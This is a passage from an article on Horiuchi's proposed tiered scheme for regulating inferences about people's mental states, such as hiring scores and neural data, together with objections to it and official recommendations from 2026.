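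Further duties apply once the company produces a score, and again when someone uses it. Meeting later duties does not make up for failing to meet earlier ones, so if the chatbot drew out the answers covertly, the applicant's later consent to the score would not excuse that.

Horiuchi also wants companies to keep a record, which he calls "interactional provenance", of the task the person was doing, whether she cooperated or resisted, how the company calibrated the system, and the setting the system was meant for. An employer could then see that a vendor had calibrated its model on clinic patients, and should not assume it works on job applicants.

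### Seven questions and three tiers

Seven questions decide how strictly the rule treats a case.

| Question | Effect of a yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the trigger apply? | The scheme covers the case |
| 2. Does a system intervene in a closed loop without the person's consent? | Presumptive ban |
| 3. Is the inference, its use or the way of drawing out data hidden from her? | Ban in some combinations |
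| 4. Does the claim feed into a major decision, such as one about a job, credit or policing? | Tier 3, or a ban in some combinations |
| 5. Would refusing put her at a substantial disadvantage because she has no equivalent alternative? | Tier 3, or a ban in some combinations |
| 6. Is there an added danger, such as an invasive sensor, continuous monitoring or a vulnerable person? | At least Tier 2 |
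| 7. Could an intervention foreseeably go seriously wrong in a way that is hard to reverse? | At least Tier 3 |

A system works in a closed loop if it infers a mental state and acts on it with no independent human decision in between. Question 2 covers only interventions that could materially override or redirect a person's body, treatment, communication or reflective choices. A brain implant that changed its stimulation whenever it detected low mood would qualify if the patient had not authorised this. A chatbot that detected despair and manipulated the user into taking out a large loan might also qualify, but an app that only changed its layout would not.

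The other route to a ban requires all three of these conditions. First, the practice must be hidden (question 3) or hard to refuse (question 5). Second, the claim must concern a "core attribute", such as mental health, religion, politics, intention, or a personality trait that is highly sensitive or reveals a vulnerability. Third, somebody must use the claim to make a major decision, or to exploit a weakness in a way that impairs the person's reflective choice.

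Everything else falls into one of three tiers. A mood diary that keeps its data on the user's phone would normally be in Tier 1. Its provider must explain what the app infers and how uncertain the result is, let the user delete the data, and send nothing to third parties by default.

Tier 2 covers cases such as continuous mood monitoring in a voluntary health programme. The provider must also test whether the system works for different groups and for people who do not cooperate. Users must be able to pause the system and have mistakes corrected.

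In Tier 3, an employer must validate the score for the specific job, submit to independent review, and tell applicants what part the score plays. A human reviewer must have the authority to override the score. Where feasible, applicants must also have an equivalent way to apply that involves no inference about their minds.

### A hiring score, question by question

Suppose a service reads an applicant's old posts, estimates how outgoing she is, and sends the score to an employer filling a sales job. The employer tells all applicants about the score in advance and offers an ordinary interview to anyone who refuses to be scored.

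The trigger applies (question 1) because software produces a score about an identifiable person and the employer treats it as evidence of her personality. No system intervenes in a closed loop (2), and nobody hides the score from her (3). The employer uses it to make a major decision, whether to hire her (4). She can refuse with little disadvantage because she can have the interview instead (5). The service uses no invasive sensor and does not monitor her continuously, and she is not especially vulnerable (6). No treatment or device could injure her (7). The yes to question 4 puts the score in Tier 3, as it would a headset score used in the same way.

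Suppose the service uses the same posts to guess the applicant's religion, and the employer keeps this secret. The answer to question 3 becomes yes, religion is a core attribute, and the employer still uses the result to make a major decision, so the practice is presumptively banned. Either change alone would have left it in Tier 3, although secrecy alone would still have broken the employer's duty to tell her about the score.

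An employer could seek an exception, but would have to prove, among other things, that the practice was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that no less restrictive method would work. This would be very hard, because even a church appointing a priest could ask candidates about their faith instead of using AI to infer it.

The score for emotional instability is harder to classify. Horiuchi puts it in Tier 3 whether it comes from a headset or from old posts, but the scheme's rules could lead to a ban. Emotional instability plausibly reveals a vulnerability, which would make it a core attribute. If the employer also rejects anyone who refuses to be scored, the answer to question 5 may be yes, and all three requirements for a ban would then be met. The employer could reply that the applicant can apply for similar jobs elsewhere. Horiuchi does not settle how to treat that reply, and much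 of the scheme's effect on hiring depends on it.

Intention is on the list of core attributes, so the scheme also covers a case that the AI Act's bans miss. An employer that secretly used staff messages to estimate who planned to resign, and denied those people promotion, would face a presumptive ban.

The scheme combines the two approaches. It uses risk to decide how strict the duties are, and it entitles people to things such as notice, correction and a chance to contest a score from whoever owes those duties. But the scheme creates no new right, and each country would have to decide which authority enforces it. National law would determine whether the applicant could sue for compensation.

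### Objections to the scheme

A rule about claims could cover most software that deals with people. Horiuchi excludes ordinary software such as a spelling assistant, unless someone uses its records to make a claim about, say, depression. A chatbot that softens its tone because a user seems upset is harder to classify. A temporary output counts if it guides an immediate action, so this chatbot might be in Tier 1. Its provider would then have to let the user stop the inference without losing an unrelated service, but it is hard to see how a chatbot could talk to users well while ignoring every sign of their mood. A regulator could avoid this result by requiring evidence that the company designed the chatbot to classify moods, though that would bring back the problem of companies that never name what their systems detect.

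Regulation might also make worthless scores look respectable. Horiuchi replies that coverage does not make a score valid or admissible, and that an employer who cannot justify a score must stop relying on it. This is a good answer as long as somebody checks the justification. Without checks, a vendor could advertise its product as compliant and let customers assume it was accurate.

Another objection is that existing law is enough. Horiuchi would compare the laws duty by duty and add nothing where a country already provides an equivalent safeguard. The scheme would add much less in the EU, because the GDPR and the AI Act's rules on hiring software overlap with many of the Tier 3 duties. For example, official guidance on the GDPR already says that the rules on automated decisions still apply when human review is only token. The scheme would change more for job applicants in Colorado.

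Horiuchi concedes that the thresholds are provisional. Phrases such as "substantial disadvantage" require judgement, and evidence might eventually favour two or four tiers instead of three. The larger problem is that companies would answer most of the questions about themselves, so Access Now's objection about incentives applies here too. The employer, for example, would decide whether refusal puts applicants at a substantial disadvantage. Horiuchi would make companies record the evidence for each answer and reconsider it when circumstances change. Tier 3 also requires independent review, but an employer that wrongly answered no to questions 4 and 5 might never reach that tier.

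The rule would be harder for small organizations to meet. An employer in Tier 3 must show that a score works for its own applicants, and a vendor's general evidence would not be enough. The employer would need data on about 85 people for the usual statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3 with applicants' questionnaire answers, and about as many again for each group it checked separately. A supermarket chain could easily collect this much data, but a firm that interviews ten people a year could not. The small firm would probably have to give up the score, which is reasonable if nobody can show that the score works there. The same requirement would be harder to justify for a small clinic that wanted to use mood monitoring to help its patients.

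Horiuchi tested the scheme only on hypothetical cases. A first practical trial could ask several regulators to sort the same products into tiers and check whether they agree. That would show whether the questions are clear enough to use, but not whether using them reduces harm.

### Regulating harmful uses alone

In The Transmitter, José Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues for use-based rules partly for the sake of basic research. US states define neural data differently, which makes it harder for laboratories to know how they may collect and share brain recordings. A rule about use could allow a vision study and still stop an employer from rejecting someone based on the same kind of recording.

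In the applicant's case, such a rule might forbid employers from basing hiring decisions on inferred emotional instability. It would work equally well whether the inference came from a headset or from old posts, and it would apply even if the software rejected her without storing a score. In the United States, it would also be easier to defend against a free speech challenge.

Horiuchi accepts most of this. He thinks rules about activities and uses should take priority wherever lawmakers can define the harmful act directly and make someone responsible for evidence, review and remedies. His trigger would also not cover many laboratories, because it excludes aggregate research results that nobody can link to a person or use to make decisions about them.

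The two approaches differ most before anyone makes a decision. Suppose a data broker holds instability scores for a million people and has not yet sold them. A law that only restricted hiring decisions would give those people no way to see their scores, correct them or stop the broker from passing them on. Under Horiuchi's scheme, the broker's duties would begin when it produced the scores, and it would have to keep records of how it produced them.

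Lawmakers could close part of this gap by treating the sale of a score as a harmful use in itself. They would then need to define which scores the ban covers, which is the same problem that Horiuchi's trigger raises. Even the ban on hiring decisions needs some definition of an inferred trait, or employers could avoid it by changing a label. A use rule can at least keep the definition short, because the definition has to work only in the settings lawmakers name.

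### What official bodies recommended in 2026

Three official reports in 2026 concentrated on neurotechnology and did less than UNESCO to address inference from other data.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published its statement *Governing neuro-AI* on 8 September. The group wants governments to move beyond a narrow focus on data and look at whole "infrastructures", meaning the devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. That would help when a company combines a headset's recordings with its customers' messages. The group compares the potential of these systems to that of large language models, which draw on and shape people's thoughts and emotions. But it defines neuro-AI as AI combined with neurotechnology, so the statement doesn't cover a service that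 reads only old posts.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on neural data in October. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes the paper's study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies separated "inferred data", such as conclusions about someone's emotions drawn from brain activity, from the physiological data used to infer them. That distinction would help a legislature that wanted to regulate scores as well as recordings. An OECD analyst said rules should be "risk-based" and "context-specific", which is close to UNESCO's advice on tiers. The paper is about neural data, so its advice is not a recommendation on scores inferred from text.

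Jared Genser, outside general counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, pointed to another finding, that the companies reported contact with medical device regulators but almost none with data protection authorities. He recommended starting with neural data and the inferences drawn from them, and said the United Nations was converging on this approach. UNESCO's recommendation does not support that claim, because it also covers non-neural data.

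A report by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supports Genser better. The report is dated 27 August, and a senior UN official presented it to the General Assembly on 15 October, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). Guterres recommends that states ban compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in justice systems, including brain-based lie detection and attempts to decode intentions or memories. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) reports that he also wants neural data to have the highest level of legal protection. His recommendations are not binding, and they would not stop police from using a lie detector that analysed a suspect's voice.

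Some makers of brain devices have a commercial reason to prefer a broader rule, because a law that covers only neural data burdens them and spares competitors who infer the same things from behaviour. Thomas Oxley, who heads the brain implant company Synchron, co-wrote the World Economic Forum article that called for protection whatever the data source. His interest may help explain why support for source-neutral rules extends beyond privacy scholars, though it does not make the argument wrong.

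Courts can also apply an existing right regardless of where the data comes from. Since the 2000s, police in India have used a test in which a suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that she experienced the events. In 2010, India's Supreme Court considered a related brain-wave test along with polygraphs and narcoanalysis (questioning under the influence of drugs). According to Inside BCI, the court ruled that forcing a suspect to undergo any of them violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. The ruling applies whether the police measure her brain or her pulse, but they may still test her if she consents before a magistrate.
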